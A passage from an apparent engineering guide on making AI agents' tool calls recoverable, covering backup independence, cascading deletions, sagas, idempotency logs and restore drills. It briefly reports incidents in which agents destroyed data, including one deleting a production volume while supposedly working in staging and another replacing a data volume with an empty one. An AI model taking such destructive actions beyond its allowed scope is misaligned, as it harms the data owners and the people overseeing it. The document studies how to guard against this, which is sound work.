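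A reviewer can check whether a copy is independent by listing everything the agent could delete, such as the volume, the project and the account, and asking whether the copy would survive each deletion. The reviewer can also check whether any credential within the agent's reach could be used to delete the copy. Storing the copy in another data centre doesn't protect it from the agent if one token can erase both the copy and the original.

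Restoring a backup can also affect the other backups. Railway's Postgres guide says a restore removes any newer backups, while its page on backups says the newer ones stay on the old volume. If the Postgres guide is correct, an agent that restores too old a backup could delete the one it needed. A team should find out which page is correct before giving an agent a restore tool.

Even an independent backup can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) relays a claim by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent deleted a finished season of *The Challenge* from a production server. The programme's director blamed a failed backup system, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. Without an explanation of how the backup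 failed, it is hard to tell which safeguard would have helped.

### How a deletion spreads to other systems

Backups are one kind of dependent data. An ordinary delete call may also trigger changes in other tables, in other companies' systems and on people's laptops, and restoring the original record often doesn't undo those changes.

Child records are the most common example. Suppose a customer table has a deletion mark, but the table of customers' addresses doesn't. When an agent deletes a customer, the application marks the customer's row, then applies its rule of removing everything that belongs to a deleted customer. It can't mark the addresses, so it erases them. Clearing the mark later brings back a customer with no address. A cascade rule in the database itself, however, runs only when the purge job removes the customer's row, because a soft delete leaves that row in place.

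Adding a deletion mark to the address table fixes this, but the restore tool then has to clear only the right marks. If it clears all of them, it also brings back an address that the customer deleted last year. The application can avoid this by giving every row it marks in one call the same deletion number, and restoring only the rows with that number.

Triggers and webhooks spread changes further. A trigger is code that a database runs when a row changes. A webhook is a message that one system sends to another when something happens. Marking a customer's row as deleted may fire a trigger that recalculates a sales total, then a webhook that notifies the billing system that the customer has gone. In Abdelwahab's sample code, Railway sends events as soon as someone commits a change, before the 48-hour wait ends. A system that receives such an event can act on it while the deletion is still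 reversible, and cancelling the deletion doesn't take the event back.

In Roboflow, deleting a project automatically cancels any training jobs still running for it, according to the company's documentation. This saves money if the deletion was intended. If it was a mistake, the project can be restored from the trash, but hours of computing may be lost, so a team needs to know whether the jobs can resume.

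File synchronisation repeats a deletion on every connected device. If an agent deletes a file from a shared folder on one laptop, the synchronisation program reports this to the server, the server moves its copy to the trash, and the other laptops remove theirs. Restoring the file on the server usually restores it on all of them, but it cannot recover edits that an offline laptop had not saved or sent, because the server's trash never had them. Depending on the product, those edits may end up in a separate conflict copy or be lost.

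A database replica is a second server that repeats every change made on the first, normally within seconds. It keeps a service running when a machine fails, but it deletes the same rows as the original. PostgreSQL lets an administrator delay changes on a replica, which makes it usable as a recovery copy for a very short time. With a one-hour delay, someone who notices a bad DELETE after 20 minutes has 40 minutes to stop the replica and copy the rows out.

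Restoring a deleted account rarely restores its credentials. Suppose an agent deletes a service account that looks unused. The system disables the account, revokes its keys and removes it from its permission groups. When an administrator restores the account, its name and settings return, but the old keys may stay revoked. Someone then has to issue new keys and install them in every program that used the account, and a nightly export may fail before anyone remembers that it depended on the old keys. This is a practical reason to keep credential changes in R3.

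Search indexes cause a problem that is harder to notice. Many applications keep a separate search index and remove a record from it when the record is deleted. If the restore tool changes only the database, the record exists but searches don't find it. An agent that searches for a customer whose record was restored this way may conclude that the record doesn't exist and create a duplicate. The restore tool should also add the record back to the index, and a scheduled rebuild of the index can add any records the tool misses.

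### A restored customer with a cancelled subscription

Suppose a company sells software for $300 a month, and its customer database keeps deleted records for 30 days. While merging duplicate customer records, an agent deletes one that wasn't a duplicate.

1. At 10:00 on Monday, the agent calls the delete tool, and the application fills in the customer's deletion mark.
2. The application sends a webhook that reports the deletion.
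3. An automation that someone set up two years ago receives the webhook and cancels the customer's subscription at the billing service.
4. At 09:00 on Tuesday, a colleague notices that the customer is missing and restores the record.
5. The application clears the mark and sends a webhook that reports an updated customer. The automation has no rule for that message, so it does nothing.

| | Before the call | After the call | After the restore |
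|---|---|---|---|
| Customer record | Live | Marked as deleted | Live |
| Subscription | Active at $300 a month | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Next invoice | Due on the 1st | None | None |

The restore worked as designed, and the customer details match a copy of the row from Monday morning. But the company has stopped charging a customer who is still using the product, and it will miss $900 in payments if nobody notices for three months. Many billing services treat a cancelled subscription as final, so someone has to create a new one. If the price for new subscriptions has risen to $360, they also have to remember to apply the old price.

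The customer record alone might qualify for R1, but the subscription is R2 at best, so this delete should still wait for approval.

After PocketOS restored its old backup, it had the opposite mismatch. Its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks. Until Railway recovered the newer data, the database and the billing system reflected different dates, which tends to happen when a restore reaches only one of two linked systems.

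The company in the example could fix the automation by delaying the irreversible step, cancelling the subscription, until the purge after 30 days. The automation would pause the subscription on a soft delete and resume it at its old price on a restore. The team would have to check what happens if an invoice falls due during the pause.

A simpler option is to lower the tier only for customers without an active subscription. The gateway can check for a subscription before each deletion, let the agent proceed if there isn't one, and otherwise send the deletion to the approval gate. For an agent tidying up old duplicates, this might remove most of the approvals with very little engineering.

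### Tracing what a call changes

A reviewer can't find a cascade like the one in the example by reading the delete tool's description, because the automation belonged to a different system and nobody had mentioned it. The following procedure takes longer but is more likely to find such cascades.

1. List the dependents. The database can supply its own foreign keys, which link child rows to their parents, and its triggers. The team should add webhooks, scheduled jobs, synchronised folders, search indexes, replicas and backups, and ask the people who run the connected systems what they do when a record disappears.
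2. Run the call on a copy. The copy needs realistic data and the same triggers and automations as the live system. It should send its outgoing messages to a stand-in that records them.
3. Compare the system before and after the call. This covers the contents of every table, the list of backups, the credentials and the messages that the stand-in recorded. Then restore the record and compare again, since any remaining difference is an effect that the restore doesn't reach.
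4. Repeat the test for each route to the data, including the dashboard, the API, the command line, direct SQL and any maintenance tools.
5. Keep the old tier for any call with an effect that the team can't trace.

The copy has to be separate from production. If it still holds production keys or real webhook addresses, the test could cancel real subscriptions. The PocketOS agent was supposedly working in staging when it deleted the production volume. For a Postgres database on Railway, point-in-time recovery is a convenient way to make the copy because it creates a new database service and leaves the original running. The team still has to replace any live addresses and keys stored in the data before connecting the copy to anything.

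Railway's Postgres guide suggests comparing the number of rows in each table after a restore. Row counts are quick and would reveal the missing addresses, but not a cancelled subscription, because its row is still there. The guide's example also uses a PostgreSQL statistic that is only an estimate. Comparing the exported contents of each table, or a checksum of every row, also finds changed values. The comparison should be repeated after the nightly jobs have run, because some automations don't react until then.

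The list of routes should include ways to replace data as well as ways to delete it. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) claimed that Railway's own AI agent, while trying to recover from an incident, had attached an empty volume in place of one holding 433 MiB of data. This is one customer's unconfirmed report, but a test of delete calls alone wouldn't cover this kind of replacement.

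Under step 5, some calls will always need approval. If a webhook goes to a partner company that won't say what it does with the message, the sender can't show by testing that the effect is reversible. The team can turn that webhook off for changes the agent makes, or delay it until the purge, and then run the trace again.

A trace can also go out of date, because anyone who can add an automation can add a cascade, usually without knowing that an agent's tier depends on there being none. The company can ask people to register new webhooks and triggers on the tables that the agent may change, and return the affected calls to the old tier until someone has traced them again.

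## When outsiders have seen or acted on the result

A team can trace and repair changes in systems it controls, but it has no undo command for people outside. They may have learned something from the agent's mistake, or they may have acted on it. Either way, the team can often put its own record back exactly as it was while the consequence remains, as in these invented examples:

| The agent's mistake | What the undo restores | What remains |
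|---|---|---|
| It makes a salary spreadsheet public for two minutes | The private setting | Any copy that someone downloaded |
| It emails a client a quote meant for a competitor | At best, the client's mailbox, if a recall works | What the client read |
| It cancels a hotel room, and the hotel resells it | The booking in the company's travel calendar | The hotel has no room |
| It marks an unpaid order as paid, and the warehouse ships it | The "unpaid" status | The parcel is on a van |
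| It offers shares worth $95 at $9.50, and someone buys 200 | The right price for later buyers | A trade that costs the seller $17,100 |

### Information that someone has learned

Suppose the agent makes the salary spreadsheet public at 11:00 and a colleague makes it private again at 11:02. The sharing settings are restored, but nobody can take back a copy that a stranger downloaded at 11:01. An access log can help the team find out whether that happened and whom to inform. A log with no visits is reassuring only if it covers every way to read the file, including copies that other servers may have cached. Such a log also can't justify a lower tier, because nobody knows at the time of the call who will open the file.

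The team's options after a leak depend on what leaked. If the spreadsheet held an API key, the team can replace the key so that the leaked copy no longer works. There is no such remedy for people's salaries or medical histories.

Email is a disputed case. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. A correction works well for a wrong meeting time if the recipient reads it before setting off, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential attachment. Because the same email tool can send both, R4 is the safer class for the tool, although many messages don't need that much caution.

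### Decisions that someone has made

Suppose an agent cancels a hotel room at 10:00, the hotel resells it at 10:20, and a colleague notices the mistake at 10:30. The company's travel calendar may keep deleted bookings for 30 days, but the undo window for the room lasted only 20 minutes. Nobody at the company could have predicted that, because it depended on when another guest booked the room. A reviewer should look for a promise from the hotel, such as a right to reinstate a booking within 24 hours. Without one, it is safest to assume there is no undo window.

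Database researchers have studied a similar problem. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) calls a transaction "externalized" once another transaction has read its updates. The transactions that read those updates are its dependents. These dependents are in the same database, but the reasoning also applies to outsiders such as a hotel or a supplier.

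In the paper's example, a customer returns goods. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. To erase the sale completely, the shop would have to reverse both, along with anything that followed from them. Compensation leaves those effects in place and brings the database to a consistent state, though not necessarily the one it would have reached without the sale. Before an agent gets a tool for cancelling sales, someone at the shop has to set a policy on whether to cancel the supplier's order and whether to give the customer a full refund or store credit.

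### Sagas: a compensating step for every step

The usual way to organise compensation comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which deals with long-running database transactions that hold up shorter ones. *SAGAS* proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions make up for the completed ones.

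The compensating steps run in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If *T* stands for a step and *C* for its compensation, and the fourth step fails, the full sequence is

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

The fourth step needs no compensation as long as it failed without changing anything. But a saga makes each step's result visible to other people as soon as the step finishes, so they may rely on it before the saga fails.

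A compensating step often can't restore the old value. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop with 100 lamps, where an agent reserves 50 by mistake. Another customer then reserves 10, which leaves 40. If the compensating step resets the stock to 100, the shop loses track of the other customer's reservation and may sell those 10 lamps twice. The step should instead add 50 to the current stock, which gives the correct figure of 90.

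Percentage changes need more care to undo. If an agent gives someone who earns $1,000 a week a 10% raise, and a manager then adds $5, the person earns $1,105. Taking 10% off to undo the raise leaves $994.50, but the right answer is $1,005. The tool has to record that it added $100 and subtract that amount.

Once outsiders have acted on an increased number, a decrease can't always reverse the increase, although Stonebraker and colleagues also say that it always can. Suppose the lamps have sold out and an agent changes the stock from 0 to 50 by mistake. If customers buy 30 before anyone notices, subtracting 50 leaves a stock of −30. The shop owes customers 30 lamps it doesn't have, and must find more or give refunds.

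The compensating steps also have to survive a crash. According to Stonebraker and colleagues, many developers can write and test a saga, but few get it right when the server crashes. If the server fails after the first of three cancellations, the other two bookings may stay in place. The program should therefore save its progress after every step, including the compensating ones, and carry on from there when it restarts. Korth also says that compensation must finish once it has begun.

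Some steps, such as handing over money from a cash drawer, have no compensation. Stonebraker and colleagues say that such a step must come last, so that no later step can fail. If a process seems to need two such steps, the designer should split it into two processes that each end with one. Holding a message before release, as described earlier, is one way to enforce that order.

### Cancelling a trip with SagaLLM

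Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of language-model agents. In their main example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. Once the traveller has approved the plan, the system books it in five steps:

| Step | Booking | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Cancel and pay any fees |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
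| 3 | Train to Cologne | Cancel under the railway's policy |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| 5 | Flight home | Cancel and pay any fees |

If the Cologne hotel is full, an ordinary saga cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order. SagaLLM also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which, uses it to find the ones to cancel, and then replans only the affected part of the trip.

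A model may lose track of details during a long task, so SagaLLM keeps a record outside the model's context of everything needed to cancel, including confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation policies and their deadlines. A team that builds its own cancel tool needs the same record, because without the confirmation number an agent may be unable to cancel a booking that the airline would have refunded.

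Chang and Geng say that a failed task ends with everything back in its original state, which overstates the result for bookings with cancellation fees. If cancelling the three bookings costs $150, $40 and nothing, the traveller has no trip and $190 less than before, so the bookings belong in R2.

Cancelling everything is also wasteful if another hotel in Cologne has a room. Stonebraker and colleagues suggest giving each step its own instructions for failure, such as retrying, trying an alternative, backing out or asking a person. The Cologne step could try two other hotels within the budget before it cancels anything. Zhai and colleagues reduce waste when a user changes a request halfway through. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before it, and redoes the rest. In tests with simulated tools, the results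 were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent threw away roughly one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

SagaLLM's own tests provide little evidence about real cancellations, because no hotel or airline had to accept one. Chang and Geng used four planning problems and compared SagaLLM with four models available in March 2025. In one problem, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade it. SagaLLM addresses this by saving each person's situation and having small, separate agents check the constraints, which is useful for planning.

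### What a mistaken order costs

In an earlier example, an agent ordered 500 printer cartridges for an office that needed 50. Suppose the cartridges cost $40 each, or $20,000 in total. The seller allows cancellation before shipment, but only of the whole order. It keeps 5% and refunds the rest within 14 days. Someone at the office notices the mistake in time and cancels. Before the office can reorder, another customer buys the seller's remaining stock, so the office has to buy its 50 cartridges elsewhere at $46 each.

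| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation fee | 5% of $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Refund delay | 14 days' overdraft interest on $19,000, at 12% a year | $87 |
| Lost stock | $6 extra for each of 50 cartridges | $300 |
| Total | | $1,387 |

The office can find out the fee before it orders, and it can estimate the cost of the delay if the seller keeps to its refund deadline. The cost of lost stock is much harder to limit. For a common cartridge, the office can check that several sellers have it and set a maximum price for a replacement. If the item were the only spare part for a stopped production line, losing it could cost far more than the fee.

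With a budget approved in advance, as R2 allows, a middle tier that lets the order go ahead and notifies someone is reasonable if the following conditions hold:

- The tool reads the seller's cancellation terms before it places the order, and sends the order to the approval gate if it can't find them.
- The cancellation deadline leaves enough time to notice the mistake and decide what to do.
- The office would accept the result of a cancellation, including the wait for its money.
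- The budget covers the cancellation cost of all the agent's open orders together. A budget of $3,000 covers two orders like this one, which could cost $2,774 to cancel, but not three.

The $1,387 applies only to mistakes caught before the deadline. After that, the office may be stuck with 450 cartridges it doesn't need, at a total cost of $18,000. A middle tier therefore also needs a limit on the size of each order, set at an amount the office could afford to lose occasionally.

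The fee may not cover the seller's losses either, since the seller may have turned other customers away while the 500 cartridges were set aside. A supplier could raise its fees or close the account if an agent cancels often, so the tool should count the agent's cancellations.

### Notices that go out with a change

Many changes trigger notifications that the agent didn't intend to send. Suppose an agent moves a meeting from Thursday to Friday, and the calendar emails the guests, two of whom work for another company. An hour later, a colleague moves the meeting back to Thursday. The calendar entry is the same as before, but one guest has already changed a train ticket.

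Waghmare and Sufi's convention classifies a change only by whether the change itself is recoverable, so the meeting could be R1. The convention is practical because so many business systems send notices. If every notice counted as a disclosure, hardly any shared edit could move to a lower tier. But the guest pays the same for the new ticket whether or not the agent meant to send the notice. The convention is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that, for R1, no outsider has received or acted on the changed state.

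When Sufi's AI-assisted review disagreed with the registry, it was nearly always more cautious. Of his 148 ratings, 67 were higher than the registry's and 6 were lower. Of the higher ratings, 35 moved a tool to R4, including 20 of the 33 tools that the registry had placed in R3. Waghmare and Sufi say that a reviewer who counts every possible notice or observation may choose a higher class, but they don't say how many ratings this affected. Because Sufi mostly approved an AI's suggestions, the review is better evidence that the boundary is unclear than that the higher classes are right.

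Another option is a separate label for actions whose results outsiders may have seen. Protective Computing's *Reversibility Boundary Table* (2026), written for the app PainTracker, has a category called "Reversible with disclosure boundary", in which the product's own state may still be recoverable. A reviewer who sees a label like this knows to check both whether the data can be restored and what other people may have learned in the meantime.

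A team can settle most cases by looking at who gets the notice and what they are likely to do when they read it. A colleague who hears that someone edited a document will probably do little about it. A customer who hears that the company has rejected their insurance claim may hire a lawyer, so it makes sense to treat that change as a sent message. Turning the notice off removes the problem, but then if the agent rightly moves a meeting, the guests won't know. It is usually better to delay the notice until someone has had time to check the change.

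### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring the agent itself can cause a new mistake outside the system. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 and then crashes. The framework that runs the agent restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of paying, so it pays again.

An idempotency key should let the bank recognise the repeat, but this fails if the agent makes up the key itself. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language model may write a slightly different request after a restore, even at settings meant to make its output repeatable. If the new request has a new key, the bank treats it as a new payment. They tested this with Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that checked for repeated keys. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore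 did. The test is small and uses one model, but it shows clearly that the duplicates came from the restore.

Agent frameworks can repeat finished work even when no model varies its output. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with fixed scripts instead of a language model. After a forced shutdown, LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows are told that earlier code in a step may run again and that they must make this safe. A payment tool that is safe in one framework may therefore pay twice in another.

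The approval gate can also cause duplicate actions. Khan found that when several processes delivered the answer to one approval request at the same time, every process ran the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings. His fix makes each process try to claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so that one succeeds and the others stop.

#### A log that the restore doesn't touch

The remedy is a durable log of outside effects, kept somewhere that a restore of the agent can't roll back. A log file in the agent's working folder won't do if the checkpoint covers that folder. For a payment of invoice 1047, the payment tool would work like this:

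1. It looks up invoice 1047 in the log. If the log shows a completed payment, the tool returns the saved result and doesn't pay again.
2. If there is no entry, it creates one with the supplier, the amount and a new idempotency key. The database allows only one entry per invoice, in case two processes try at once.
3. It sends the payment with that key.
4. It saves the bank's reply in the log.

If the program crashes between steps 3 and 4, the log contains a key but no reply. The tool then resends the request with the same key, and the bank returns the original result. The tool has to do this soon, because some services store keys for only a limited time.

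For services that don't accept idempotency keys, Stonebraker and colleagues describe a fallback in which the program reads the relevant value before the request and again if no reply comes. Suppose an account held $8,000 before a $500 payment. If it now holds $7,500, the payment probably went through, and if it still holds $8,000, the program can try again. If it holds any other amount, a person has to find out what happened. A $500 deposit between the two readings could hide the payment, so the method is dependable only if the service locks the account during that time, which few outside services are likely to do.

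Some actions have no invoice number to look up. ACRFence proposes that, after a restore, a second language model compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as request numbers and times. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the old reply. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested this part, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. It might block a genuine second payment of $500 to the same supplier, so an invoice or order number is safer wherever one exists.

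The log is also useful when a person rewinds the agent on purpose. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, must remain traceable to the state that authorised them. If each log entry includes the task and the approval behind it, the rewind tool can list every payment, booking and message that came after the checkpoint and still stands. The person can then decide which to cancel before the agent starts again.

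## Testing that the earlier state comes back

An undo can also fail inside systems that the team controls. The command may run without an error but restore only part of the earlier state, or it may restore all of it and erase what a colleague has done since. Having an undo command is therefore weak evidence that a call is recoverable, and a team should test the command before lowering the call's tier.

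*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 600 changes to a simulated agent's settings, tools and files, along with steps to undo each one, and then tested the undo steps from a range of starting states. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) had undo steps that failed. Many of these failures occurred because the model had only a limited set of undo operations. With a larger set and up to four attempts, each followed by feedback from the test, the model produced working undo steps for 180 of the 197.

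Tests of an undo need to cover more than one starting state, even for a simple setting. If an agent sets a timeout to 60 seconds, the undo should restore the old value if there was one and delete the setting if there wasn't.

### Restoring a file that someone has edited since

Waghmare and Sufi tested file recovery with 48 combinations of text, situation and restore method. They used four versions of a short text, which differed in character set and line endings. In some situations, another person edited the file after the agent did. All four versions gave the same results:

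| Situation | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit is lost | Restore stops, and both edits stay | Agent's edit goes, and the later edit stays |
| Later edit on the same line | Later edit is lost | Restore stops, and the file stays as it is | Restore stops, and the file stays as it is |
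| No saved copy available | Agent's edit never runs | Agent's edit never runs | Agent's edit never runs |

In all eight tests where another person later edited the file, restoring the whole copy erased that person's work. A check that only compared the file with its original text would have passed all eight. Waghmare and Sufi therefore test separately whether the mistake is removed and whether later work survives.

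The second method, a guarded restore, never destroyed anyone's work, but when it stopped, the agent's mistake was still in the file, leaving someone to fix it by hand. This will rarely happen in a file that only the agent edits. In a document that ten people edit all day, most restores would stop, and the call would be closer to R3 than R1.

#### How a three-way merge decides

A three-way merge compares two versions of a file with a third, called the base. When a restore tool uses this merge to undo an agent's edit, the base is the file as the agent left it, and the other two versions are the copy saved before the edit and the current file. The tool must therefore save a copy just after the edit as well as one before it.

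Suppose an agent wrongly changes a workshop's start time, and a colleague then changes the room for lunch:

| Version | First paragraph | Second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the agent's edit | The workshop starts at 9:00. | Lunch is in room 4. |
| As the agent left it (the base) | The workshop starts at 10:00. | Lunch is in room 4. |
| Now | The workshop starts at 10:00. | Lunch is in room 7. |
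| After the merge | The workshop starts at 9:00. | Lunch is in room 7. |

In the first paragraph, only the saved copy differs from the base, so the merge takes the saved text. In the second, only the current file differs, so the merge keeps the colleague's text. If the colleague had instead changed 10:00 to 10:30, both versions would differ from the base on the same line, and the merge would report a conflict between 9:00 and 10:30.

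*Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for versioning data, handles that case differently. Its selective undo produces the state that would exist if the mistaken operation had never happened but all the later ones had. If someone has since written to the same place, the undo has no effect, so 10:30 would stay. That is right if the colleague chose 10:30 independently, but wrong if they were only adding half an hour to the agent's mistaken time, so it is safer to ask them.

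A merge can also give a bad result without a conflict. If the colleague had added a third paragraph saying "The coach leaves the hotel at 9:30", the merge would keep it and restore the 9:00 start, so everyone on the coach would be late. *Baseline* warns that later operations may depend on the one being undone. Comparing lines can't detect such a dependency, so someone should read the merged text if the result matters.

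Git, the version control program, has a `merge-file` command that a restore tool can use. A return value of zero means a clean merge, a positive value is the number of conflicts, and a negative value means an error. By default, the command overwrites the current file with its result, including any conflict markers. A safer approach is to send the result elsewhere with the `-p` option and replace the file only after a clean merge. The tool should avoid the options that settle conflicts automatically. With the versions in the order used here, `--theirs` would favour the saved copy and erase the colleague's change to the line. Git's manual warns that unimportant matching lines, such as braces in program code, can lead to wrong merges, so a team should run its usual tests on restored code.

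#### Saving only what the agent changed

A narrower saved copy avoids many of these conflicts. In 300 tasks, Sah and colleagues made one change, then a second, legitimate one, and tried to undo only the first. A restore counted as successful if it removed the first change, kept the second and altered nothing else.

| Method | Second change in a different part of the system | Second change in the same part |
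|---|---|---|
| Restoring a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restoring only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Undo steps written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The results agree with Waghmare and Sufi's file tests on a larger and more varied set of tasks, although all the tests ran in a simulated system held in memory. Saving the touched values always worked except when both changes affected the same list or other container. If the agent adds one item to a list and a colleague adds another, writing back the old list removes both. The model's undo steps never succeeded where saving the values failed, so a team that can save the old values directly has little reason to ask a model for an undo procedure.

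### Undoing a Git commit

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and the database program SQLite. They ran 32 tests, using two texts in each of 16 situations, and got the same results when they repeated the whole set.

Git stores a project's history as a series of saved versions, called commits. A developer first places changes in a staging area and then commits them. The documented way to undo the agent's commit was a soft reset, which moves the branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files or the staging area. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured, even when the staged version of a file differed from the version in the working folder.

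A soft reset did not fully undo the agent's commit when that commit completed a merge that a developer had left pending. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps a marker called `MERGE_HEAD` that points to the other branch. The agent's commit cleared this marker and two related ones. The soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not the markers. The project then looked as it did before, but Git had no record that a merge was in progress. If the developer commits again, Git will record an ordinary commit instead of a merge commit, and a later merge of the same branch may raise conflicts that the developer has already resolved.

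The registry had put the commit tool in R1. Waghmare and Sufi now say this label needs a condition, although another recovery procedure might work. A gateway could check for `MERGE_HEAD` before each commit and, if it exists, send the call to the approval gate.

The soft reset also went wrong when a colleague committed after the agent. The command reset the branch to `HEAD~1`, the commit before the latest. The latest commit was the colleague's, so the undo removed that one from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was not lost, because the file was still on disk. In both tests, a guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest stopped the undo.

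Any undo that simply reverses the most recent change can reverse the wrong one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a one-command undo in the coding agent OpenDev that reverses the most recent file operation in its log. If the agent has made another edit since the mistake, the first undo reverses that edit instead. The log also contains only operations made through the agent's own tools, so it wouldn't include a colleague's edit.

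It is safer to identify the mistaken step and add a new change that reverses it. Git's `revert` command does this, although Waghmare and Sufi didn't test it. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a video editor, shared by people and agents, that takes the same approach. To remove one earlier step, the agent reads the project as it was before that step and writes a new edit, so the later edits stay.

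Another of the Git tools clears the staging area. The apparent undo, staging the file again, worked only when the staged and working versions were the same. If a developer had kept editing after staging, it staged the newer text instead of the version they had originally staged.

### Undoing changes in SQLite

The obvious way to undo a database update, the SQL command ROLLBACK, had no effect in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. ROLLBACK cancels an open transaction, and the update tool had already committed the change by the time it replied.

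What did work was a conditional reverse update, which writes back the old value only if the agent's value is still there. Suppose an agent changes a product's price from $40 to $45. The undo would be:

`UPDATE products SET price = 40 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 45`

If the price is still $45, the update restores it to $40. If a colleague has since changed it to $48, the update's condition matches no rows and the price stays at $48. In the tests, this conditional update restored the target row when nobody else had written anything or when someone had changed a different row, and it kept the newer value when someone had changed the same row. The database reports no error when the command changes no rows, so the restore tool has to check how many rows changed to avoid reporting an undo that never happened.

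The tests of table creation show that requiring an exact match with the earlier state can be too strict in one case and too weak in another. The leftover table from the agent's automatic numbering, described earlier, is called `sqlite_sequence`. SQLite creates it with the first table that uses AUTOINCREMENT and uses it to store the highest row number so far. A user can't drop it, as SQLite's *autoinc.test* confirms, so an exact comparison fails even though the leftover table is harmless.

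In the other case, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it before the undo. Neither the table nor the row had existed in the earlier state, so dropping the table restored that state exactly. The comparison therefore passed even though the undo had deleted the other person's row. A guard that checked for rows added later stopped the drop in both tests and kept the row.

### Recovering a draft from a closed browser tab

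Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests also varied how the web page saved its text and how the user tried to get it back. The tests covered 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, and each case gave the same result when repeated. "Full" means that the final draft returned.

| How the page saves text | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari | Restarting with the same profile, Chromium and Firefox |
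|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Empty | Full | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, storage that lasts for the tab's session | Empty | Full | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, local storage after every edit | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Plain text box, local storage after the first edit only | Earlier draft | Full | Earlier draft | Earlier draft |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty | Empty | Not tested |

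Only the page's own autosave worked in every column. It saves the text in the browser profile's storage, so the page can load it again however the user returns. Without autosave, the draft survives only if the browser keeps the contents of closed tabs and the user reopens the tab instead of typing the address.

Even autosave failed when Chromium and Firefox restarted with a separate profile, because the new profile couldn't read the old one's storage. Browser agents often start each task in a fresh profile, so recovery could work when a person tests it in their everyday browser but fail for the agent that closed the tab.

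On the page that saved only the first edit, a test that checks only whether the text box contains some text after the restore would pass, even though the user has lost everything written since that edit.

### Running a restore drill

These experiments show that particular undo procedures can fail, but not how often they fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose small, invented examples to probe specific claims, and repeating them with another text adds little. In every experiment, one writer finished before the next began, and none tested crashes, expired retention periods, changed permissions or file metadata. A team has to fill these gaps by testing its own tools, preferably on a copy of the system that can't affect production.

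A drill for an agent that moves old client folders to the trash could go as follows:

1. Write down what has to come back. For a client folder, this might be the files, their location, the people who can open them and the links that point to them. Also write down what may differ, such as the "last opened" time.
2. Record that state, then have the agent make the mistake with its real tool and credentials.
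3. Have someone else make two changes. One should be elsewhere, such as a new file in a neighbouring folder. The other should affect the same item, such as a new folder with the same name as the deleted one.
4. Restore the folder from the account that would do it after a real mistake.
5. Check that the mistake is gone, that both later changes survive and that nothing else has changed. If the restore stops because of a conflict, record that a person had to finish it.
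6. Note how long the restore took, including any time spent finding the right version or waiting for someone with access. This is the *time to restore* that has to fit within the undo window.
7. Make the backup or capture fail on purpose, and check that the agent's next call goes to the approval gate.

It is easy to use the wrong account in step 4. The engineer who sets up the drill often has administrator rights and can restore almost anything. If the drill uses that engineer's account, it shows only that an administrator can restore the folder, which isn't enough for R1.

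The later changes in step 3 test writers acting one after another. To test for a race, someone should also save a change during the restore, because a guard may check that a file hasn't changed and then overwrite an edit made just after the check. The conditional SQL update avoids this by checking and writing in a single step. *Cassette-Editor* avoids it with a lease that gives one agent run the sole right to make changes, so people can't edit the document manually until the run ends or pauses.

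#### The agent's own memory

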